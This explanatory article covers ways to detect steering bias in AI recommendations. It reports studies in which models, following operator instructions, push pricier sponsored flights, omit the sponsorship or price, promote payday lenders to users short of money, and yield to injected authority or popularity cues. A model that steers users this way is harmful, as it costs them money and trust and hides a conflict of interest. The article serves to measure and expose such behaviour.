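# Detecting steering bias in AI recommendations when accuracy stays the same

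## How a recommendation can be correct and still be steered

Steering bias is a consistent tilt in an AI model's recommendations toward particular options for reasons other than the user's needs. It may favour a famous brand, a product of the company that built the model, or a drug whose maker has paid for an advertisement. The usual tests tend to miss it because they measure how often answers are correct, and many of the questions people ask chatbots have several correct answers.

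Suppose a doctor describes a patient with moderate depression and no other illness to a model, and asks twenty times which drug to try first. Sertraline and escitalopram are both common choices, and most of the answers name sertraline. Then someone puts an advertisement for escitalopram above the same description, the doctor asks twenty more times, and most of the answers name escitalopram. A pharmacist who checked the forty answers one by one would find nothing wrong with any of them. This example is invented, but HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) reports on a study of drug advertising in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which researchers observed shifts of this kind.

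The doctor has to ask many times because a language model's answers are generated partly at random, so they can vary. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. After the words "I would start with", the model might give "sertraline" a probability of 0.6 and "escitalopram" 0.3. The probability that the model recommends sertraline is the total probability of all the texts that end up recommending it. There are too many of these texts to work through, so testers estimate the total by asking repeatedly and counting how often the model recommends sertraline.

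This calculation uses all the text that comes before the answer, including the question, the earlier conversation, any web page the model has looked up, and any advertisement. An advertisement therefore needs no special mechanism to have an effect, because adding it to the text changes the probabilities.

The variation is easy to find in practice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice from chatbots, notes that repeated requests can return different products or sources. In medicine, *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on four short hospital cases that call for a doctor's judgement, such as whether to transfuse a patient with borderline haemoglobin. Each model received each case in five separate sessions, because such decisions have no single correct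 recommendation and one answer could not have shown any variation.

Sertraline also provides a real example of correct answers that differ. Its best-known brand name is Zoloft, and a grader would accept either name because they refer to the same drug. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that models recommend, counted which name the models used for different kinds of asker. Among responses that named sertraline, 16.5% used the brand name, alone or with the generic one, when the asker was a clinician, compared with 35.3% when people asked about themselves. The corresponding shares were 13.4% and 36.7% for aripiprazole (Abilify), and 67.1% and 85.0% for lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse). This exploratory analysis covered three drugs, and it isn't evidence of steering, since patients may simply know the brand names better. But checking only whether the model named a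 suitable drug would have missed these differences.

### Why the score does not move

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a key or rubric for marking the answers. A key may list one correct letter per question, while a rubric may describe which answers the grader should accept. Accuracy is the share of answers marked correct. A question's acceptable set is all the options that would be marked correct. For the patient above, it contains sertraline, escitalopram and probably some other drugs.

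The operator is the company that deploys a model in its own product, such as a pharmacy chain that runs a chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. The promoted option is the one that an advertiser, sponsor or owner would gain from having recommended. For example, if the pharmacy chain uses the system prompt to ask the model to mention its own brand of painkiller, that painkiller is the promoted option.

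Now suppose that a question has four possible answers, that A, B and C are acceptable, and that D is wrong. The model's expected accuracy on the question is the total probability of the acceptable set:

accuracy = p(A) + p(B) + p(C)

The formula contains only the sum of the probabilities of A, B and C. Probability can move from B and C to A without changing that sum, as long as D's probability stays the same. In the following invented example, A is the promoted option.

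| | A (promoted) | B | C | D (wrong) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the promotion | 32% | 32% | 32% | 4% | 96% |
| With the promotion | 56% | 20% | 20% | 4% | 96% |
| Change, in points | +24 | −12 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the directional shift, the change in how often the model chooses the promoted option once the influence is added. Here it is 24 percentage points, so 24 more users in every hundred receive a recommendation for A, while the benchmark score is unchanged.

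More testing of the same kind would not help, because marking each answer only as right or wrong discards which option it named. A larger benchmark would only estimate the same 96% accuracy more precisely. The fix at this stage is easy, since the tester already has the answers and only needs to record which option each one named.

A high accuracy score doesn't protect against steering, and a more accurate model leaves more room for it because there is more probability to move among the right answers. In the example, the promoted option, A, could rise from 32% to 96%, a shift of 64 points, without changing accuracy. A weaker model that spread its answers 20/20/20/40 would score 60%, and A could gain at most 40 points from the other acceptable answers.

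If A, B and C are all acceptable, it can still matter which one the user gets, though for some questions it does not. "Acceptable" only means that a grader would not mark the answer wrong. A rubric for antidepressants may accept a drug that costs five times as much as another, or one whose side effects a particular patient would mind. Any rubric has to set a cutoff, and the score does not reflect differences among the options that meet it.

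### A key with one right answer

If an answer key accepts only one answer per question, steering can't swap one correct answer for another. But benchmarks report average accuracy over many questions, and steering can leave that average unchanged if gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

With the same shares, suppose A is the right answer to a third of the questions, B to another third and C to the rest. Suppose also that the model's shares do not depend on the question. Before the promotion, the model names A, B and C 32% of the time each, so it is right 32% of the time whichever answer is correct. After the promotion, it is right on 56% of the questions whose answer is A and on 20% of the others. The average is (56 + 20 + 20) / 3, which is again 32%. A's share has risen by 24 points, but accuracy under the stricter key is unchanged.

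A model whose answers do not depend on the question is a poor one, and an accuracy of 32% is about what guessing among three options would give. The same cancellation can happen with a good model. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every question, and picks each of the other two plausible options 8% of the time and D 4% of the time. Suppose also that promoting A raises its share by 16 points when A is correct, and by 8 points, taken from the correct answer, when A is wrong.

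| Right answer | Model is right, before | Model is right, after | Model names A, before | Model names A, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 96% | 80% | 96% |
| B | 80% | 72% | 8% | 16% |
| C | 80% | 72% | 8% | 16% |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 32% | 42.7% |

The model now names A almost 11 points more often, and its accuracy is still 80%. In this version, the promotion causes some users to receive wrong answers and others to receive right answers more often, and the average hides both effects. The numbers were chosen so that the effects cancel exactly, but a net change of half a point would look just as harmless on a published leaderboard. A tester who reported accuracy separately for each right answer would see the pattern, because accuracy would rise on questions where A is correct and fall on all the others.

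### When accuracy does react

Accuracy moves when the keys are unbalanced. With the shares from the earlier example, and with k standing for the fraction of questions whose right answer is A, the promotion adds 24 points on that fraction and removes 12 points on the remainder. The change in accuracy is

24k − 12(1 − k) = 36k − 12 points

which is zero only when k is one third. If A is the key in half of the questions, accuracy goes up by 6 points, from 32% to 38%. If A is the key in a tenth of them, accuracy falls to 23.6%. So a promotion can improve a benchmark score. This might well happen where the promoted option is a market leader and the key, following common practice, names the market leader often. A tester who watched only for falling scores would take the steering for progress.

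Accuracy also changes when the promotion favours a wrong option. If the advertisement had been for D, and D had gained 24 points at the expense of the others, the shares would have been 24/24/24/28 and accuracy would have fallen from 96% to 72%, a drop any evaluator would notice.

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) compares recommendation agents' accuracy before and after adding biasing cues, including appeals to authority, marketing language and claims that everyone else is choosing an item. On the shopping task, Google's Gemini-2.5-pro fell from 86.5% to 40.5% in its worst listed condition. In other conditions it lost 10 or 24 points, and in one it gained 5. The newer Gemini-3-pro mostly held steady or rose slightly in the same tests. A drop in accuracy can therefore reveal manipulation that moves a model away from the answer marked correct, but stable accuracy is much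 weaker evidence that no steering occurred, because a cue that moves the model between two acceptable items would leave the scores unchanged.

### Direction, noise and ordinary error

A set of recommendations can look odd because of ordinary error, noise or direction, and each calls for a different measurement. Ordinary error is the share of answers outside the acceptable set, here the 4% that named D. Noise is variation from random sampling: a model with a true share of 32% for A may name it 27 times in one batch of a hundred and 36 times in the next. Direction is a repeated shift toward the same option. The error rate doesn't measure direction, because a model can make many errors without favouring any company, or favour one company in every answer without making any errors.

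To tell a directional shift from noise, a tester mostly needs to ask the same question enough times. With 100 answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference between 32% and 56% is about 7 points, so the 24-point shift stands out clearly. With five answers in each condition, the standard error is about 30 points, and the same shift would be hard to distinguish from noise. Landon and colleagues used five sessions per case, which can reveal that a model's answers vary but would be far too few to measure a directional shift on one case. A tester can make up for this by pooling many cases that share a promoted option.

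The tester also has to name the promoted option in advance. Some option always rises between two batches of answers by chance, so someone who looks for a favourite afterwards will find one. Developers can remove this variation by setting the model to always pick the most probable token, but that hides how strong a preference is. A model with a very slight preference for A will then name A every time, just as a model with an overwhelming preference would.

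A tilt in recommendations need not have a commercial cause. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial covering over 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China, and measures how a chatbot talks about different kinds of care. The chatbot attached cautions to 69.7% of its mentions of medication in general, 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of Traditional Chinese Medicine. It recommended diagnostic tests without any such caution 94.5% of the time. The study links this large, consistent tilt away from drugs and toward tests to guardrails that developers install to protect patients and to limit their own legal exposure. Only the first motive concerns the user's needs, so whether the tilt counts as steering bias depends on how much of the caution each motive explains, which cannot be determined from the percentages alone.

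Detecting this kind of steering requires comparing the recommendations with something other than an answer key. Researchers have compared them with the best option available to the user, with the same model's answers without the promotion, with the spread of recommendations an unbiased adviser would give, and with what the model told the user about the influence. Many studies use more than one of these comparisons.

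### Advertising inside a correct answer

Now that companies have begun to put advertising into chatbots, sellers have a direct interest in which accurate answer a chatbot gives. *Sponsored Question Answering* (Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) gave an early formal account of how a platform might sell influence over that choice. The platform first writes an organic answer, without taking money into account. It then merges this answer with each advertiser's text to make a set of sponsored answers, and the advertisers bid to have theirs shown. In the paper's example, a user asks which book most computer science programmes in the United States use to teach Python. The organic answer is Book X. The sponsored answer still correctly names Book X as the one most programmes use, but adds that Bookstore Y sells it.

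In this design, the platform shows the answer with the largest sum of user utility and bid. Suppose the answer with Bookstore Y is worth 10 to the user and attracts a bid of 1, while the answer with Bookstore Z is worth 8 and attracts a bid of 4. The platform shows the answer with Z, which totals 12 against 11, and charges Z 3, the smallest bid that would have matched Y's total. Both answers name Book X, so both pass a correctness check, but the user receives the less useful one. The numbers here are invented, but the rule comes from Mordo and colleagues, who prove in general that the winning answer need not be the one that maximises user utility.

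A group at the University of Michigan seems to have been the first to build a working system of this sort and run it through standard benchmarks. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) added an advertising engine to OpenAI's GPT models in *GenAI Advertising*, a preprint later published in a journal as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025). A language model sorted each conversation into one of 576 narrow topics and inferred the user's demographics, interests and personality from the chat history. The engine then picked one of ten products listed under the topic, at random, as a stand-in for an auction. Its full list held 6,556 products and brands. It instructed the chatbot to work the chosen product subtly into its reply, and kept that product until the subject changed. On a random sample of 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, 433 replies contained the chosen product.

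The team tested how the advertising instructions affected answer quality by running GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks with and without them, four times each, leaving out the user profiles.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Without ads | With ads | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 64.59% | 62.22% | −2.37 |
| HumanEval | Writing working code | 30.80% | 28.20% | −2.60 |
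| MGSM | Grade-school math | 70.26% | 69.42% | −0.84 |
| MATH | Competition math | 29.34% | 28.94% | −0.40 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 48.16% | 48.39% | +0.23 |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 25.97% | 26.86% | +0.89 |

*Ads That Talk Back* describes the result as a very slight loss of roughly 2% on certain benchmarks. The slides for the paper put the loss at 2–3% on reasoning, math and coding, which is more than the table above shows for math. The two larger losses in the table, on MMLU and HumanEval, could be due to chance. The team used 250 questions from MMLU and 164 from HumanEval. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points for MMLU and 2.5 for HumanEval. Comparing results question by question would reduce this uncertainty, but the table gives only averages.

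The more important limit is that the benchmarks used questions, such as algebra problems, whose answers don't involve brands. The scores could therefore measure whether the instruction to advertise made the model worse at unrelated work, but not whether the model favored one product over another, however strongly. Someone who saw only the benchmark table would conclude that almost nothing had changed, even though the chatbot was placing products in more than four out of ten replies.

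The experiment does not measure directional shift. The engine often added a product to an answer instead of changing which product the answer recommended. In one example from the slides, a user asks for help with a personal portfolio website, and the returned code contains a placeholder link to LinkedIn. The figure of 433 in 1,000 also has no matching count for the model without ads, which would have mentioned some of the same products anyway.

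Scores did drop on one test, MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended conversations. The judge model (a language model that labels or scores another model's answers, here GPT-4o) rated the version with ads lower in every category. Ratings of overall quality can therefore reflect an awkward insertion that scoring against an answer key would miss. But a lower rating does not show which product benefited, and a smoother insertion might not lower the rating.

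The user study suggests that ads can be inserted smoothly enough for users to take them as ordinary suggestions. The 179 people who completed it were recruited online for what they were told was a study of a chatbot's personality. They used the chatbot for four short tasks, such as a meal plan or a cover letter, and then used it freely for a few minutes. It ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, and it showed no ads, ads without a label, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link. Participants rated GPT-4o with unlabelled ads as more helpful and more credible than GPT-4o with no ads. Ratings fell when the ads were labelled, although only about half of the people shown the label noticed it. One participant said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". Another saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies and assumed they were there because they are popular and trustworthy, which is a sensible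 guess for someone who sees only one conversation. The exact differences deserve little weight, because each group had only 28 to 31 people and the engine advertised in every reply where the product was even remotely relevant.

### What later studies added

Later work has strengthened the finding about users more than the one about benchmarks. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments that tested five frontier models in a realistic shopping setting with 2,012 participants, about eleven times as many as in the Michigan study. The conditions ranged from ordinary search placement to covert persuasion by the model. The experiments measured which product people selected, which shows the direction of steering directly and requires no answer key. The models were highly effective at moving people toward sponsored products, and most participants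 were unaware of it. Two of the Michigan researchers, Tang and Shin, have since drawn the same lesson from their own results for a general audience in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026).

Benchmarks designed for advertising can share the weakness of the older ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026) has people compare two versions of an answer that contains an ad. They judge which version reads more naturally, makes the ad more visible, keeps the rest of the answer more useful, has the ad they would sooner click, seems more trustworthy, and is their overall preference. These are sensible measures of ad quality, but none covers whether the ad changed which option the model recommended, so a version that replaced one good product with another without saying so could do well on all six.

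Until recently, there was little evidence on commercial steering in health advice. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* collected studies of commercial preference and found measurable cases outside medicine, including seven code-writing models that systematically favoured certain service providers and sometimes silently replaced the service the user had specified. In consumer health, it found two relevant studies, neither of which demonstrated systematic commercial steering. The review treats the figures from other fields as proof that the mechanisms can be measured, but warns against expecting effects of the same size in health.

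## The view that a recommendation should be judged by its cost to the user

On one view, steering matters only if it harms the person who follows the advice. A chatbot that knows of ten equally good hotels at the same price still has to name one first. If it always names the one that pays it a commission, the guest pays no more and gets just as good a hotel. By this standard, steering users among equally good options is harmless, and testers should look for recommendations that leave users worse off.

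Ryan Liu, who studies chatbot advertising at Princeton, told Yashee in an interview for The Indian Express that the company wants to make money, the user wants to get their money's worth, and a conflict arises when the chatbot can't serve both. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar distinction in remarks quoted in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. He said that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be catastrophic for users' trust in ChatGPT, but that earning the same fee on whichever hotel the chatbot judged best would probably be fine.

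The view also suggests a remedy, which is to score acceptable options on price, risk or fit where they differ. Steering that hurts the user will then lower the score. The tester doesn't need a copy of the chatbot without the promotion or have to find out who paid whom. The test also ranks cases by seriousness, so a push toward a ruinous loan counts for far more than a push toward one of two similar hotels.

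### Measuring the loss

Regret is how much worse the recommended option is for the user than the best one available. If U(k) is the value of option k to the user and U* is the value of the best option, then recommending k has a regret of U* − U(k). Because a model's answers vary, a tester averages over them, weighting each option by the probability p(k) that the model recommends it:

expected regret = sum over all options of p(k) × (U* − U(k))

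Accuracy is a crude version of the same measure. If every acceptable option is worth 1 and every wrong one is worth 0, expected regret is the probability of a wrong answer, or 1 − accuracy. A more detailed score gives options graded values instead of only 0 or 1.

If two flights differ only in price, with a sponsored one at $1,200 and an unsponsored one at $500, recommending the cheaper flight has no regret and recommending the sponsored one has a regret of $700. A model that chose by tossing a coin would have an expected regret of $350 per user.

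A loss of $700 is more serious for some people than for others. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, allow for this by writing the user's utility as

U = V − c/w

where V is what the flight is worth to the user, c is its price and w is the user's total wealth. If V is the same for both flights, the regret is 700/w. That comes to 0.35 for someone with $2,000 and 0.0035 for someone with $200,000, a hundredfold difference for the same ticket.

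### The sponsored flight

Wu and colleagues ran the most extensive test of this kind, on 23 models from seven families. It covers seven ways in which a chatbot can put its operator's interest first. The chatbot may recommend a more expensive sponsored product, bring up a sponsored product when the user asked for something else, describe it too favourably, or leave out its price or the fact that it is sponsored. It may also send the user to a paid service for something it could do itself, or promote a service likely to harm the user.

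In the main experiment, the model acts as a travel assistant on a booking website, and a customer wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The system prompt lists three sponsoring airlines, picked at random from 23, and states the operator's interest softly. In one version, the model is told to "try to guide customers" toward the sponsors, and in another, that company guidelines recommend favouring them. The model then sees two flights, a sponsored one priced between $1,200 and $1,500 and an unsponsored one between $500 and $699, and has to suggest one. If prices are spread evenly over those ranges, the sponsored flight costs about $750 more on average, and in roughly five cases out of six costs more than twice as much.

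Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Landes gives the number as 15 in *Study Finds That AI Shopping Agents Are Manipulating Consumers*, but the figure in the paper is 18. The table below lists the average rates for four of the models and applies each to the $700 example.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Expected regret with a $700 gap |
|---|---|---|
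| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | $581 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | $350 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | $259 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | $196 |

GPT-5.1 did no better for the customer than a coin toss. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the sponsored flight 28% of the time on average, but almost never when it reasoned before answering, so nearly all of those choices seem to come from answers it gave without reasoning.

The three wordings of the soft cue in the system prompt led models to recommend the sponsored flight at statistically indistinguishable rates. When the researchers added a stronger instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, many models recommended that flight less often, though few stopped altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more often, at rates that often exceeded 90%. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) has since repeated the flight test on twelve models.

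### Richer and poorer customers

Each prompt also described the customer. The richer customers were neurosurgeons, senior lawyers or technology executives, while the poorer ones worked in fast food or a warehouse, or were single parents. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time. Reasoning widened this gap. It raised the rate for richer customers by 17.5 percentage points (±10.4) and lowered it for poorer ones by 9 points (±10.5), though the decrease could be due to chance.

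Which group did worse depends on the measure. In dollars, the richer customers lost more, because the models recommended the expensive flight to them more often. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the poorer customers lost more. Suppose the poorer customer has $2,000, the richer one has $200,000, and the expensive flight costs $700 more. The expected loss is then 0.486 × 0.35 = 0.17 for the poorer customer and 0.641 × 0.0035 = 0.002 for the richer one, a ratio of about 76 to 1.

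The size of the difference for any one model is less certain. Liu told Yashee that in one setting Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored product to 74% of high-income users and 27% of low-income ones. The paper's main text gives the model's rate for poorer customers as 0%, and its appendix gives 8% with reasoning. The prompts also varied the reason for the trip along with the customer's wealth, so a model might have been responding to the reason. The richer customers were mostly travelling for pleasure, to a concert or to see friends, while the poorer ones had a pressing problem, such as a relative whose care had fallen through.

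A follow-up experiment avoids some of this by stating the customer's wealth and the commission outright. Wu and colleagues fitted the answers to a standard model of choice:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ × r × c₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ is the price of the other one, and r is the commission rate, which was 1%, 10% or 20%. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and α is a model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. A large β means that the model recommends this flight less often when the extra cost is high relative to the customer's wealth, and a large γ means that it recommends it more often when the operator earns more. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, and GPT-5.1 had 0.81 and 0.35. Most models responded more to the customer's cost than to the commission. For most of them, though, these two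 factors explained only a small part of the variation in answers, and a high α accounted for much of their tendency to recommend the sponsored flight.

The researchers then gave the customer only enough money for the cheaper ticket. The models still recommended the sponsored flight 21.4% of the time on average, and Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did so 82.3% of the time. When the customer could afford neither ticket, the average rose to 31.5%.

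### Interruptions, omissions and payday loans

In the second experiment, the customer names the unsponsored flight and asks to book it. GPT-5.1 with reasoning mentioned the sponsored alternative in about 94% of cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it every time. No model misstated a fare, duration or stopover, but many left out information. On average, 21% of answers that mentioned the sponsored flight omitted its price. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku account for much of that average, with rates of about 90%, while most newer models rarely or never omitted the price.

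On average, the models hid the sponsorship in 65% of such answers, much more often than they hid the price (21%). Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported in September 2026 on the version of the paper accepted by a conference on language models, and gave 55% for sponsorship and the same 21% for price. Claude 4.5 Opus had one of the lowest rates of recommending the expensive flight in the first experiment. In the second, it never left out the price and almost never described the sponsored flight as the better one, but it failed to mention the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. It would therefore rank near the top if judged by cost to the user, but near the bottom if judged by disclosure.

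The third experiment is about math help and money problems instead of flights. When asked for help with a math problem, every model tried to solve it, but several also recommended a sponsored study service. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of replies, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25% and GPT-5.1 in none. In the other half, a user is short of money for an expense such as rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin. The system prompt instructs the model to promote two payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when it believes this is "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of replies. All the other models did so at least 60% of the time, and some reached 100%, although the prompt had given them a reason to refuse.

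In all of these experiments, the sponsorship was inside the chatbot's own advice. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not change ChatGPT's answers.

### Attaching a persuasive cue to a worse option

A second design uses ordinary accuracy in place of a regret score. The tester builds cases with one clear best option and attaches a persuasive cue to a worse one, so a model that follows the cue loses accuracy.

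*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* applies this design to reviewing papers, shopping and hiring, with 200 cases in each. In the shopping cases, the best product meets every requirement in the user's query and each rival misses exactly one. In the hiring cases, the best candidate meets all three criteria (education, experience and skills) and the others meet two. The best papers have average reviewer scores above 7, while the rivals score between 5 and 6. The researchers add the cue to one of the worse options, such as an affiliation with a famous laboratory, a claim of 10,000 sales in the last month or a "flash sale" notice.

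The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, obtained by subtracting the paper's "before" figures from its "after" figures.

| Cue | Gemini-2.5-pro | Gemini-3-pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers: authority | −32.5 | −38.0 | −10.0 | −17.0 |
| Papers: popularity | −25.5 | −12.0 | −8.0 | −16.0 |
| Shopping: authority | −10.0 | −9.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Shopping: popularity | −24.0 | −28.5 | −19.5 | −18.5 |
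| Shopping: marketing | −2.5 | +0.5 | −18.0 | +0.5 |
| Hiring: authority | −20.5 | −42.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |

Two of these values differ from those stated in the paper. Its text gives Gemini-3-pro's loss to authority cues on papers as 32.5 points, but its table shows 38.0. The table lists the same model's loss to popularity cues in shopping as 24.5 points, but the accuracies fall from 84.0% to 55.5%, a loss of 28.5 points.

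Authority and popularity cues lowered accuracy for all four models wherever the researchers tried them, while the marketing cue had a large effect only on GPT-4o. Small changes deserve little weight because Gemini-3-pro's shopping accuracy before any cue ranged from 72% to 94% between sets of runs.

Even in this design, accuracy can understate the steering. When GPT-4o reviewed papers with an authority cue, its accuracy fell by 10 points, but it chose the promoted paper 14 points more often. The extra 4 points came from cases where it would otherwise have chosen another weak paper, so the switch didn't affect accuracy. A system prompt warning the model to guard against such cues reduced both changes to 3.5 points.

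The researchers also varied how much better the best option was. When GPT-4o chose between job candidates, an authority cue cut its accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5% if the other candidates missed one of the three criteria. If they missed two, accuracy was 98.5% without the cue and 99.0% with it. The cue stopped working once following it would have meant an obviously worse hire. A tester who used only cases with a large quality gap would have concluded that the cue didn't affect GPT-4o.

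### Is the cheapest flight the best one?

Gary Leff, the travel writer behind View from the Wing, objects that Wu and colleagues treat the lowest price as the best outcome for the user. On a long one-stop journey in economy, he points out, the dearer flight is sometimes better. A wealthy customer may also be happy to pay extra for Emirates over British Airways, in which case recommending it more often to such customers is good service. (He adds that the models were told to favour sponsors, an objection about where the preference comes from.)

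Wu and colleagues' formula shows when he would be right. The more expensive flight is the better choice if its extra value to the customer exceeds the extra cost divided by the customer's wealth. With a $700 gap, the threshold is 0.35 for the customer with $2,000 and 0.0035 for the one with $200,000, so a slightly better seat could justify the price for only the wealthier customer. If the flights are equally good, the more expensive one is never the right choice, though greater wealth makes the regret smaller.

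The flights in the experiment were close to equal. All of them leave New York between 16:05 and 17:30 and land in Mumbai between 14:10 and 16:25 the next day, and all but one make a single stop. The airlines differ in reputation, but the researchers chose the sponsors at random, so a better airline was as likely to be the cheaper option as the more expensive one. Leff's point could explain a preference for the more expensive flight in some pairs, such as Emirates against a less comfortable airline, but not a rate of 83% across all pairs. It is weaker still when the customer can't afford the recommended ticket.

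Another way to meet the objection is to have the user state what they want. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* reports on a 2026 preprint in which researchers from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University ran 325,000 trials on 13 models, using fictional user profiles. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to low-income users, and GPT-5's gap was $107. Leff could defend both gaps as a reasonable guess about taste. When the user asked for the most affordable flight, the gaps shrank to about $20. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap was still $208, which can't be defended as a guess about taste because the user had asked for the lowest price. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

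Outside such cases, testers often have no agreed measure of user benefit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on price, and that users may also care about a flight's time and length. For an antidepressant, someone would have to decide how many dollars it is worth to avoid a given amount of nausea, and two sensible patients could disagree. The weights given to such factors can determine whether a recommendation counts as harmful. An operator that scores its own chatbot could pick weights under which its own products come out best, and then report no regret.

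The cue-injection test has the same problem, though it is harder to see. It assumes that a cue leaves the quality of an option unchanged. One of its hiring cues rewrites a weaker candidate's résumé to include a degree from MIT and a leading job at Google. Education and experience are two of the three criteria, so a model that changes its recommendation may be applying those criteria.

Testers can avoid choosing weights by using only cases where one option is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Any sensible set of weights then gives the same ranking. But steering may be weakest in these cases. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that models generally resisted advertisements for clinically inferior drugs, even though advertising raised the share of answers that chose the promoted drug from 35% to 47.6% overall. Much of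 that increase came from choices between suitable treatments, where a score for clinical benefit would fall little or not at all.

### When the user loses nothing

A tilt of the same size can raise users' expected regret, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on prices. In the earlier example, a promotion moved 24 points from B and C to A. Suppose that all three are equally good. If A costs $40 more than the others, expected regret rises by 0.24 × $40, or $9.60 per user. If all three cost the same, expected regret does not change. If A costs $40 less, expected regret falls by $9.60 per user, and the promotion has helped.

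Someone who cares only about the user's loss can accept all of this. A promotion that leads people to a cheaper and equally good product benefits them, whatever the advertiser's motive.

The sellers of B and C would disagree, since each has lost more than a third of its recommendations to a rival whose product is no better. If chatbots become a common way to choose products, those sellers will have a reason to spend money on promotion instead of on quality or lower prices. Users might then pay more for all three products, even though no single recommendation cost a user anything. A defender of the view could add these later costs to the score, but the tester would then have to predict how a whole market responds to the chatbot, which is far harder than comparing two fares.

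## The view that the test is what changes when only the promotion changes

The sellers of B and C lost customers because a rival advertised. A score for the user's loss doesn't account for that complaint, but another view of steering does. On that view, a recommendation should depend only on the user and the options. If adding a promotion changes the recommendation while the user and the options stay the same, the promotion has steered it, whether or not the change harms anyone.

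An advertisement for escitalopram adds no information about the patient with moderate depression, so it doesn't make the drug more suitable (unless it contains a relevant fact that the model lacked). Suppose the model names escitalopram 25% of the time without the advertisement and 60% of the time with it. Then 35 of every 100 answers, though medically correct, name the drug only because the prompt included a drug company's text, and a doctor asking for advice about a patient would want to know that.

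People already hold human advisers to this standard. If a doctor always prescribed whichever of two good antidepressants the last sales representative had praised, every patient would get a good drug, but they could still complain that the representative's judgement had replaced the doctor's, which they had come for. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, made the same point in a news release that HealthDay quotes. He said a clinically reasonable answer can "still raise an important question about why the AI arrived at that answer".

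The standard does not require an agreed best answer. Gary Leff's objection to the flight experiments was that the dearer flight is sometimes the better one. In a comparison of this kind, a sincere preference for Emirates would appear both with and without the promotion, and would cancel out. The tester doesn't have to decide how many dollars a comfortable seat is worth, or how many it is worth to avoid nausea. If x stands for everything about the user and the options, an adviser that a promotion does not steer satisfies

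p(A | x, with promotion) = p(A | x, without promotion)

for every option A.

Language models suit this kind of test better than people do. A researcher can't show a doctor the same patient twice, once after a sales visit and once without it, because the doctor would remember. A model has no memory of the last conversation when it starts a new one, so it can serve as its own control. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes an April 2025 study that used the same idea but varied the patient's background, where a test for steering varies the advertisement. Researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. They found that models could recommend different treatments for the same condition solely because of the patient's social or demographic background.

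### Running a paired test

A paired test asks the same question with and without one factor and keeps everything else the same. The tester begins by choosing cases with several acceptable options, such as four drugs that a guideline allows for the same patient. If only one answer were right, a push toward another option would cause errors that ordinary accuracy would reveal. Cases in which the model always picks the promoted drug even without the promotion aren't useful either, because the drug's share can't rise. If the tester uses trial answers to decide which cases to drop, those answers should not count in the result. In some of the remaining cases, the promoted drug's share will have been low in the trial only by chance, and it would rise the next time without any promotion.

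Apart from the promotion, both versions of a question need the same wording, down to the punctuation, because models can react to small changes in phrasing. They also need the same patient, list of drugs, system prompt, model version and sampling settings. A simple way to keep the text the same is to write one template with a slot for the promotion above the case, and fill the slot in only one version.

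A model may favour whatever comes first in a list, so both halves of a pair should use the same order. The order should also rotate from pair to pair, because if the promoted drug always came first, the result might hold only for drugs at the top of a list. With four drugs, the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each drug in each position once.

The tester then asks each question repeatedly, each time in a new conversation. If one conversation contained several questions, an advertisement from an earlier question would still be in the text when the model answered later ones, including those meant to have no advertisement.

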